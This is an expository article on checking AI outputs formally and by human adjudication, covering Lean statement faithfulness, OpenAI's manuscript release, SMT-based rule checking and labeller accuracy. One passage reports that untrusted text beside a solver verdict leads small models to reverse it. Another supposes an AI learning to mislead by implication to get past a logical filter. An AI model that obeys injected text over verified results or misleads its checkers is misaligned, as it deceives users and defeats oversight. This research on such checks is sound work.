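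e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose 30% of the statements are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the faithful ones. Then 79% of the statements it rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% of the statements are unfaithful, the figure falls to 8%. As translators improve, more of the work of checking them consists of clearing good translations that the judge wrongly rejected.

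The newer models' results leave some doubt. Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations as well as Astra's, and its review missed about one error in six on translations that people had already graded. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the 189 translations from each model that GPT-5.2 accepted, so each model's overall error rate is unknown.

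One of Opus's errors also shows how hard it can be to spot a mistake in the definitions. The original statement counts the commutative groups of a given size (a group is a set with a well-behaved multiplication). Opus's version compares the groups using Lean's default multiplication on the underlying set instead of each group's own, so it treats them all as the same and the count is always 1. For size 4, the correct count is 2. To notice the error, a reader has to know which multiplication Lean uses when the statement doesn't name one.

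### Layers of checks on a translation

Mei and Douglas add tests that don't depend on a model's reading. A translation has to pass all four of their checks:

1. Direct comparison. A model reads the original claim and the Lean statement and decides whether they match.
2. Back-translation. One model sees only the Lean statement, with its definitions but without comments, and writes it out in English. Another model compares the English with the original. The translator can't be swayed by the original wording, because it hasn't seen it.
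3. Numerical test. A program turns the Lean statement into a calculation, picks points that meet the conditions and tests whether the conclusion holds at each.
4. Vacuity test. A program looks for signs that the theorem is empty. It tries a few trivial proof methods, and it also replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and runs the original proof again.

The last test catches the theorem about numbers between 5 and 10. `exfalso` and `omega` still complete the proof when a placeholder replaces "n is prime", so the proof doesn't depend on what the conclusion says. Because this part of the test needs a finished proof, it can't prevent anyone from wasting effort on an empty statement. The same test caught the contradiction in the Fresnel entry.

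Back-translation could easily miss the subtraction error. A model would probably render the faulty statement as "for every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n", which matches the original almost word for word. The numerical test would catch the error at n = 0 if the program subtracts the way Lean does. If the program used ordinary subtraction, it would compute −1 < 0 and find nothing wrong. Mei and Douglas reduce this risk by defining each function only once and fixing its numerical counterpart at the same time. In another project's data, such mismatches caused four false alarms. The numerical test also can't handle most statements about limits or infinite sums, misses an error at a single point if it doesn't sample that point, and doesn't detect when a translation covers fewer cases than the original.

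The researchers tested the full set of checks on three collections of labeled translations, against a baseline in which GPT-5.5 made only the direct comparison.

| Collection | Wrong translations among those accepted: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone | Correct translations flagged: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 45.1% | 17.6% |
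| Zhang and colleagues' data | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate problems) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The layers let through fewer errors on all three but flagged many more translations that had been labelled correct. When experts reviewed the flagged translations from Zhang and colleagues' data, they found real defects in 61 that had been labelled correct, and only 35 false alarms. In 43 of the 61, the defect was in the textbook's own statement. These reviews come from the team that designed the checks and developed them on the first collection, so outside experts might reach somewhat different numbers.

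One of the faulty originals bounds the error in approximating a function by the first terms of its power series, using a single constant C throughout a disc. For e^z with two terms, the bound requires |z| ≤ C|z|², so C must be at least 100 when z is 0.01 and at least 1,000 when z is 0.001. No constant is large enough for every z in the disc. The Lean translation was faithful, and every model judge accepted it. Only the numerical test exposed the fault. The kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of the false statement, but a prover could have spent a long time searching for a proof.

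Proving a formal statement can be easier than checking that it matches the original claim. Mei and Douglas had translated 1,326 equations from the reference work into Lean and fully proved 1,142 of them, but only 641 had passed the checks on the translation.

People can also settle the statement before anyone starts on the proof. For *MathAdv*, a model drafted each statement and repaired it using Lean's error messages, another model and an expert compared the result with the original, and a second expert gave final approval. Similarly, on Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers approve new problems before adding them, and a program checks the submitted proofs. This uses human effort efficiently because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and many provers can attempt it once it is correct.

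### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for some of them (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The manuscripts form 372 families of related results on open problems, from number theory to theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

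About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 if each family counts as one main result, had a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data. OpenAI had taken a stricter approach in August, when it published ten results, each with a Lean proof, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

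For the 42%, the kernel has checked every step, so the remaining question is whether the Lean statements match the open problems they are meant to express. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they do. An independent panel of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to release the results, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the panel's warning that its involvement does not validate them.

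Nobody knows how many of the Lean statements are unfaithful. The closest evidence comes from Mei and Douglas, who ran their checks on 617 statements from six earlier research-level Lean projects. Expert review of the flagged statements found 184 translation defects, or 30% of the 617, and 21 faults in the originals. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's model may translate better or worse than those projects did. A mismatch between the written and the formal statement also doesn't make the formal theorem false, but the defect rate is a good reason to read the statements before citing the results.

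The first errors found were in the mathematics itself. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

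A kernel catches errors like a wrong sign, because a step that relies on the error no longer follows from the step before. A kernel would also have limited the damage. A Lean proof can use an unproved theorem, but the missing proof then shows up in the list of what the new theorem depends on. In ordinary papers, a reader learns that a cited result has failed only if somebody follows the citations. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

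The three withdrawals and 14 repairs out of 722 count only the errors found in the first few days, when few people had looked closely, so the true error rate may be higher. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told *New Scientist* that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that had no Lean proof.

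OpenAI's most famous result is still under review, even though its proof has been checked in Lean. In September the company announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, described the problem as "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed analysis and verification.

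A mathematician who doubts one of the formalised results can skip the proof and read the Lean statement and the definitions behind it. The other results have only a written argument, and the quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

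## Formal checks outside mathematics: calculations, rules and code

Few claims outside mathematics follow from axioms alone, but many follow from figures or rules that the user already accepts. If somebody grants those premises, a program can settle claims such as these:

- Calculations from sourced figures, such as the claim that Australia's census count grew by 8.6% between 2016 and 2021.
- Consequences of written rules, such as the claim that a customer is entitled to a refund.
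- Properties of a program, such as the claim that it never divides by zero.

A formal check cannot establish that Australia's 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people, because arithmetic is consistent with any count. Someone could enter the number as a premise, but any conclusion proved from it would be no more reliable than the document the number came from.

### Proving the 8.6% claim

The figure of 8.6% is rounded, so the claim is true if the exact growth is at least 8.55% and less than 8.65%. Let a be the 2021 count and b the 2016 count. Then the claim is

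0.0855 ≤ (a − b) / b < 0.0865.

Multiplying everything by 10,000b removes the division and the decimals:

855b ≤ 10,000(a − b) < 865b.

With a = 25,422,788 and b = 23,401,892, this becomes

20,008,617,660 ≤ 20,208,960,000 < 20,242,636,580,

which is true. A calculator is enough here, but an SMT solver can do the same for hundreds of linked conditions. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the premises together with the opposite of the claim. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for these solvers, the census check looks like this:

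```
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const b Int)
(assert (= a 25422788))
(assert (= b 23401892))
(assert (not (and (<= (* 855 b) (* 10000 (- a b)))
                  (< (* 10000 (- a b)) (* 865 b)))))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `unsat`, so no numbers meet all the conditions. If the two counts are right, the growth must round to 8.6%.

One test isn't enough for a full verdict. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train models to work with Z3 and use three tests, which lead to these outcomes:

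| Premises alone | Premises and claim | Premises and opposite of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Possible | Impossible | Supported |
| Possible | Impossible | Possible | Refuted |
| Possible | Possible | Possible | Not enough information |
| Impossible | Not tested | Not tested | None, because the premises contradict one another |

Testing whether the premises contradict each other catches vacuous proofs, like the one about primes between 5 and 10. If someone enters both of the Bureau's 2021 totals, 25,422,788 and 25,417,999, as the value of a, the premises contradict each other, and without this test claims of 50% growth and 8.6% growth would both pass. If the 2016 count is missing, the claim is true for some values of b and false for others, so the checker abstains.

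None of these tests can tell whether a premise is true. Swap two digits in the 2016 count, so that b = 23,410,892, and the condition becomes

20,016,312,660 ≤ 20,118,960,000 < 20,250,421,580.

The proof still succeeds, as it would for any whole number from 23,398,793 to 23,420,348. Only one of those 21,556 possible counts is the Bureau's, so a successful proof is weak evidence for the 2016 figure. The conclusion here is true despite the wrong premise, but a wrong premise can also lead to a wrong verdict. If someone enters the Bureau's other 2016 total, 23,717,421, which includes overseas visitors, the solver refutes the true claim.

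### Properties of a program

Suppose an AI system writes a function that calculates growth from an old count to a new one and claims that the function never crashes. The function divides by the old count, so a solver can refute the claim by finding an input where that count is 0. If the user adds the premise that the old count is always positive, the solver can rule out a division by zero. But the proof then holds only if the rest of the program never passes the function a 0 as the old count.

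Loops are harder because a solver can't check every possible number of repetitions. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first repetition and that each repetition preserves. Suppose x and y start at 0, and a loop adds 1 to x and 2 to y until x reaches some whole number n. The invariant is y = 2x. It holds at the start because 0 = 2 × 0. If it holds before a repetition, it also holds afterwards, since y + 2 = 2(x + 1). When the loop stops, x equals n, so y equals 2n, however large n is.

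Models can propose loop invariants and explain in ordinary language why they hold. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model translates each step of such an explanation into logic so that a solver can find the faulty steps. The researchers compared all 108 translated steps from ten runs with the originals by hand. In one kind of translation mistake, the model wrote the update of x as the equation x = x + 1, which no number satisfies, instead of using separate names for the old and new values. In another, it left out a limit on a variable that an earlier step had established.

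According to the paper, these mistakes waste time but don't lead to false results being accepted. Code is easier to check formally than prose because a program is already in a formal language. Once someone has an invariant, a verifier can check it against the program. People still have to state the desired property precisely, and "the function works correctly" is no more precise than "the census missed a negligible number of people".

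### Checking an answer against a rulebook

Companies often use chatbots to answer questions about refunds, insurance or leave, where the right answer depends on written rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker for such answers called Automated Reasoning checks. When it became generally available in August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that AI responses follow a customer's rules. The team behind it, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the procedure:

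1. A language model splits the rulebook into passages. It turns each passage into variables, such as whether the visit is in low season, and conditions that connect them. A program then merges variables that mean the same thing.
2. People can review the conditions. The service flags contradictory rules, shows each condition as an "if … then …" sentence, and runs test questions whose answers are known.
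3. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange, using the same variables. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise about the visitor's funds and a conclusion that the park allows entry.
4. A solver compares the translations. Unless all three agree in meaning, the service by default reports the translation as ambiguous.
5. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules and premises. The service reports "valid" if the conclusion follows, "invalid" if it conflicts with them and "satisfiable" if the rules leave it open.

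The paper's example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in batches of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough.

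Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so the visitor is 35 cents short. With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the $32.125 spent comes to $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver produced both cases, and the service returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had each judged the chatbot's answer valid.

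"Satisfiable" is arguably too mild a verdict, because the visitor asked whether it was possible to get in, and it is. The translation left the number of credits open, so the solver treated the answer as true for some numbers and false for others. If the translation had been "no way of paying is enough", the solver would have refuted it.

A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the policy's variables can represent. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". This might pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. According to the same documentation, the service may fail on exponents and irrational numbers. It also returns findings without blocking anything, so the customer's application must handle them. The application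 can have the chatbot rewrite the answer or ask the user for more detail, and AWS suggests validating again afterward.

### How often Amazon's checker is right

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% on a test set called ConditionalQA-logic. They define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, including rejections, and the checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. By this measure, a checker that never approved anything would score 100%.

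The same table in the paper gives an overall accuracy of 42.4%, because the checker approved only 169 of the 1,131 answers that did follow from the rules (14.9%). The paper's counts give the following error rates, where a true claim is an answer that follows from the rules:

| Checker | False acceptance rate | Wrong answers among those accepted | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 85.1% |
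| Amazon's checker, one translation | 4.8% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 72.0% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 5.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) | 45.0% |

Requiring three matching translations cuts the false acceptance rate by more than half but leads to more rejections. The share of approved answers that are wrong falls less, from 7.3% with a single model judge to 5.6%, and with only 10 errors that difference could easily be luck. The logical check is most useful to a company that would rather send six out of seven correct answers to another check than approve a wrong one.

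A solver that works properly doesn't make mistakes about the formulas it receives, so the 10 wrong approvals must come from errors in translating the rules, translating the answers or labelling the test set. The advertised guarantee covers the solver's step but not these other sources of error.

### Translation errors

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes formulas that the solver can't run from formulas that run but mean something different from the sentence they translate. The first kind leads at worst to an abstention, while the second has the same fault as an unfaithful Lean statement.

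Small models often make mistakes when translating English into logical formulas. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on FOLIO, a collection of English sentences paired with reference formulas. The model's first attempt matched the reference 15.6% of the time. After training on a larger model's translations, this rose to 44.1%, and at least one of ten attempts matched 55.2% of the time. Someone checking a new claim has no reference formula, so they wouldn't know which of the ten attempts to use.

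Performance also varies by subject. In *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, Farrugia and Dingli (2026) tested a translator that scored 0.853 out of 1 on FOLIO but only 0.479 on claims about drug interactions. Their system then checked 50 medical claims against a database of 98 digitally signed facts. It verified 30, labelled one false and abstained on 19. The researchers consider the abstentions a safety feature.

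The method in *Prove What You Can* (2026) is similarly cautious with whole arguments. It leaves out any step it can't translate or prove and doesn't count that step against the conclusion.

An expert can more easily review the formal translation of a rulebook, which is needed only once, than every answer from a busy chatbot. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces the expert's work further. A model translates the rules into Lean, writes code that checks for violations, and proves that the code matches the translated rules, so a person only needs to review the translation. At run time, though, a language model usually still has to pick out the values that the code checks. If it picks out the wrong values, the check can give the wrong result despite the proof.

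### When a rule has more than one reading

Some sentences have no single correct translation into a formal language. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses a rule from Amazon's cloud services that all methods in a stage must have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its methods are the operations it offers. It is unclear from the rule whether a stage with no methods complies. Ten machine translations of the rule had four different meanings. The most common, shared by four translations, accepted an empty stage, while three other translations required at least one method. On Amazon's cloud an empty stage is a violation, so choosing the most common translation would have let violations through.

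Acar and Goldweber avoid choosing a single formula and put limits on the rule from both sides. A sufficient formula is one that guarantees the rule, so anything that meets the formula also complies. A necessary formula is one that the rule guarantees, so anything that complies must meet it. In the example,

- sufficient: the stage has at least one method, and every method has logging;
- necessary: if the stage has any methods, they all have logging.

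A checker should use the sufficient formula to certify that a stage complies, because that formula guarantees compliance under either reading. It should use the necessary formula to draw conclusions about a stage that already complies. The two formulas differ only for a stage with no methods, so a person has to decide only whether such a stage complies.

To find the two limits, a solver first sorts the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. The first search starts from a strict formula, and a language model judges separately whether the extra cases each loosening admits still satisfy the rule. If the model wrongly rejects a loosening, the final formula is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only a wrong approval can let a violation through. A second search, in the opposite direction, finds the necessary formula.

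The researchers, working at AWS, tested the method on 64 cloud-safety rules. For 44 of them, all the machine translations agreed. On the other 20, the method never chose a formula that allowed a violation. Choosing the most common translation produced such a formula five times, and letting a model choose produced one twice. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, without the sorted steps, it chose a formula that allowed violations five times and rejected every candidate six times.

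No failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In a larger test of 152 statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged. The method's proofs assume that the language model never wrongly approves a loosening. As the paper puts it, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence".

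### Turning the verdict back into prose

Users rarely see a raw solver result such as `unsat`. In many systems a language model turns the result into a sentence, and it can introduce errors of its own. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) independently confirmed a set of solver verdicts and asked five open models to report them. With no distractions, four models reported every verdict correctly. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed 4 of 240.

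The models did much worse when untrusted text beside the verdict contradicted it, as a retrieved web page might, giving the opposite conclusion in 61% of cases on average. Warning them to ignore such text reduced this to 14%. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a program that only checked the repeated verdict would have missed the error. The researchers tested only small models, not the leading commercial ones.

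When the conclusion depends only on the solver's verdict, an ordinary program can report it instead of the language model, by printing a fixed sentence for each possible result. For the census claim, the program could print "If these two counts are right, the growth rounds to 8.6%" whenever the solver returns `unsat`. This sentence also tells readers that the result assumes the counts are right.

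A conclusion can follow logically from its premises and still mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) use the premise that tariffs for France will go up 10%. In standard logic this proves that "tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because an "or" statement is true whenever either half is true. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, for which there is no evidence. Similarly, a solver that has the census count as a premise would approve "If it rained on census night, the census counted 25,422,788 people", which suggests that the weather mattered.

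Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list what readers would infer from a claim, and that the checker test each inference against the premises. Their paper reports no experiment, and they acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant inferences. They also consider the objection that people who want to mislead usually prefer plain assertions. They reply that an AI system optimised to get past a logical filter could learn to mislead by implication.

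## Human adjudication: how people reach a verdict and how often they are right

No solver could decide whether a stage with no methods complies with Amazon's logging rule, so a person had to. The other checks also depend on human adjudication, because researchers usually score a checker against reference labels, which people assigned and the study treats as correct. If people often get these labels wrong, many of the error rates in the earlier sections are wrong too.

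### Who judges and what they see

Human adjudicators include crowd workers, professional fact-checkers and subject experts. Each summary in SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, has scores from five crowd workers and three experts. Niwa and colleagues hired three professional annotators to annotate their Japanese claims. Studies of scientific or political claims tend to recruit specialists.

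Studies also differ in the material they give judges. Niwa and colleagues gave all three annotators the question, the full AI answer and the same saved web pages. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on political news. Its experts get the claim, the question, the answer and the date of the answer, but find the sources themselves. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts checked sentences from long AI research reports against the scientific literature. Judges who search for their own sources may read different evidence, so they can disagree even if both read carefully.

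### Merging several opinions into one verdict

Usually two or three people label each claim independently, and a rule merges their labels. Majority vote is the most familiar rule, but Niwa and colleagues accepted a verdict of supported or refuted over any number of abstentions, because the annotator who gave it had found a passage to back it. They used a majority vote only when one annotator chose supported and another refuted. These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

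Suppose a passage settles a claim and each of three annotators has a 60% chance of finding it. At least one finds it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), but two or more find it only 65% of the time, so Niwa's rule produces far fewer needless abstentions than a majority vote. The rule does worse on claims that no page settles. If each annotator has a 5% chance of misreading a page as decisive, the rule gives a wrong verdict 14% of the time, compared with under 1% for a majority vote.

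A rule for combining verdicts can also favour the strictest judge. In the usual version of SummEval's labels, a summary counts as consistent with its article only if all three experts gave it full marks.

Wilde and colleagues have specialists label the claims. When the specialists disagree, a senior journalist, policy expert or intelligence professional decides. This gives each claim a single label, but the labels on disputed claims each rest on one person's judgement.

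### Measuring agreement

Two judges who label nearly everything "true" will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Researchers therefore correct for chance, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For two judges and a yes-or-no label, the observed disagreement is the share of claims on which they differ. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both judges' labels combined would differ.

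Suppose two judges each label 100 claims. They both say "true" on 80, both say "false" on 8 and differ on 12, so the observed disagreement is 0.12. Of their 200 labels, 172 are "true" and 28 "false", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 172 × 28 / (200 × 199) = 0.242. Alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.242, or about 0.50. The same number of disagreements gives a much higher alpha if half of the claims are false:

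| | Both "true" | Both "false" | Differ | Plain agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 80 | 8 | 12 | 88% | 0.50 |
| Half true, half false | 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 0.76 |

Alpha also works with more than two judges and with missing labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two judges, corrects for chance in a similar way. Neither is a plain percentage of agreement, so an alpha of 0.50 doesn't mean that judges agreed half the time.

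### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two annotators will both wrongly reject a correct census count if they check it against the Census Bureau page that excludes the small territories and require an exact match. Alpha and kappa can't detect this error because they measure agreement between annotators without comparing their verdicts to the correct answer.

If two judges make unrelated errors and each is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, they agree with probability

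p² + (1 − p)².

If two judges make errors independently, 94% agreement would mean that each is right about 97% of the time. But their accuracy could be much lower at the same level of agreement if they share sources, training or assumptions.

Judges can also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Better instructions also raise agreement. In Wilde and colleagues' study, experts classified the sources that chatbots cited, and refining the guidelines increased alpha from 0.74 to 0.82. But if a guideline puts a type of source in the wrong class, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

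### Experts tested on claims with known answers

Accuracy can only be measured on claims whose answers are already known, so Huang and colleagues hid some among the sentences their experts were checking. The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their field. Each expert wrote six research questions, AI research systems produced reports on them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The experts knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

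The test set had 143 hidden claims, 120 of them false. The researchers made the false ones by altering sentences from the reports. One alteration swapped the papers credited with two findings, and another changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in every 300. A third changed one of several factors in language learners' listening scores into the primary factor. The 23 true claims were narrow in scope, and each had a citation that a model and then a person had checked.

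Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims (87 of 143), though they had reported high confidence. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the experts accepted 99.3% of the intended verdicts. So the errors were mostly oversights rather than disagreements about what the evidence meant.

The experts then went through three rounds in which they ruled on disputes:

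1. A model checker searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each claim, with its reasons and evidence.
2. Where it disagreed with the current label, the expert compared its reasons with those for the label and kept or changed the verdict. The researchers told the experts that both sides made mistakes, but not how good the checker was.
3. The revised labels became the starting point for the next round, with a stronger checker.

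Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

### What a mostly false test can show

Someone who marked all 143 hidden claims as unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the unaided experts. A score on such a lopsided set is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary claims, far fewer of which are false. Of the claims in the test set that were not altered sentences, 27% ended up labelled unsupported.

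The counts still limit how the errors can be divided. Alone, the experts made 56 errors. At most 23 of these can be rejections of true claims, so at least 33 are false claims that they accepted. The same reasoning for the last round, with its 13 errors, gives these ranges:

| | Experts alone | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 33 to 56 of 120 (28% to 47%) | 0 to 13 of 120 (0% to 11%) |
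| True claims rejected | 0 to 23 of 23 (0% to 100%) | 0 to 13 of 23 (0% to 57%) |
| Accuracy if 27% of claims were false | 20% to 87% | 59% to 97% |

The false acceptance rate therefore fell from at least 28% to at most 11%, however the errors were divided. We can learn almost nothing about true claims from the totals. If the disputes only made the experts more suspicious, their score would still have risen, but on ordinary claims they would have rejected more true ones. The experts probably did well on the true claims, which the researchers chose because they were simple and clearly sourced. If so, unaided accuracy on a normal mix of claims would be nearer 87% than 20%, but only if ordinary false claims are as hard to spot as the altered ones.

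The study was also small. With three reports per expert, its 15 test reports represent about five people.

### Better models or a better role for the expert?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better as auditors than as labellers. They also report how verdicts changed when experts saw a checker's arguments. Converted from percentages into claims, the changes match the scores before and after the first round:

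| Expert alone | Checker | Expert after seeing the checker's case | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts were right on 87 claims before the disputes and 115 after them, while the checker was right on 104. They did better than the checker because they kept 19 of the 23 correct verdicts that it disputed. But most of their improvement on their first verdicts came from 32 claims on which they had been wrong and the checker was right.

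Both explanations therefore have some support, and the experiment can't fully separate them. No group of experts rechecked their own verdicts without a checker, and none received the checker's sources without its verdict. In the later rounds the experts' role stayed the same while the checkers improved, and accuracy rose by about five points per round. That suggests better models matter, but the experts were also seeing the same claims for the third and fourth time, with more evidence each time.

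In a separate test, models replaced the experts. Each model ruled on disputes between its own verdicts and another model's, and it always did better than the other model had done alone. Results were similar whether the stronger or the weaker model ruled, and the researchers concluded that the result depends more on the available evidence than on the auditor's skill. Finding the relevant passage was probably the hard part for the experts too, since they usually recognised a good argument when they saw one.

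The procedure misses errors that the expert and the checker both make. In the table, they gave the same verdict on 80 claims, and 16 of those verdicts were wrong. Because they agreed, nobody rechecked those 16 until a different checker disagreed.

### Why experts disagree on some claims and not on others

Wilde and colleagues asked experts to judge whether about 300 claims in chatbots' political answers were true, and the experts' agreement had an alpha of only 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). The experts agreed much better on whether whole answers were politically neutral (alpha 0.72), for which they followed a detailed flowchart. If about a fifth of their truth labels were "false", as in the test set, an alpha of 0.39 means they disagreed on roughly one claim in five.

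The experts had also recorded their reasons, and most disagreements were about how strictly to read the claim, not about the facts. One claim, for example, was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can read the same speeches and voting records and still disagree about whether "most states" say this.

Agreement was far higher for Niwa and colleagues' claims. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of them, and both their labels matched the original for 94%. Chance correction explains little of the gap with NewsBench, because the 94% converts to an alpha of roughly 0.9. The task was much easier because the annotators received the passage that had decided the original verdict and only had to judge whether it supported the claim, whereas Wilde's experts had to find evidence and decide how much was enough. The 94% shows that the labels follow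 from the passages, but not that three people searching separately would have settled on the same passages or that the passages are right.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in between. Two of the researchers separately judged 300 claims that VeriScore, the claim checker described earlier, had extracted from AI answers. They agreed on 78% (kappa 0.50), and both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

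### When experts pass a claim that a model rejects

Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous. Their "true" label thus includes claims that other studies would label "not enough information". A model that had learned to apply the same standard still flagged more claims as false than the experts did.

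A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 of these disputed claims and found that in 60% of cases the model was either right or had identified a real ambiguity. One of the claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the flags the experts had already agreed with, about 85% of the model's flags were correct or defensible. Calculating from these two figures, the experts had originally agreed with only about 62% of the flags.

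This shows that experts accept some false claims, but not how many. The 60% includes debatable cases as well as clear errors, and the review covered only claims the model had flagged, so it would have missed any false claims that both the model and the experts had accepted.

### Errors in reference labels

If a test set's labels are wrong 10% of the time, a perfect checker will seem to be wrong 10% of the time. On yes-or-no labels, a checker that is wrong on 10% of claims, with errors unrelated to the label errors, will match the labels 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). As checkers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the labels.

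Several teams rechecked existing labels in 2026 and found many mistakes. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of 375 items drawn from the sentences and formulas in FOLIO and a similar collection, MALLS. Models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected labels. The small model that rarely matched FOLIO's formulas on its first attempt may therefore have been right more often than its score suggests.

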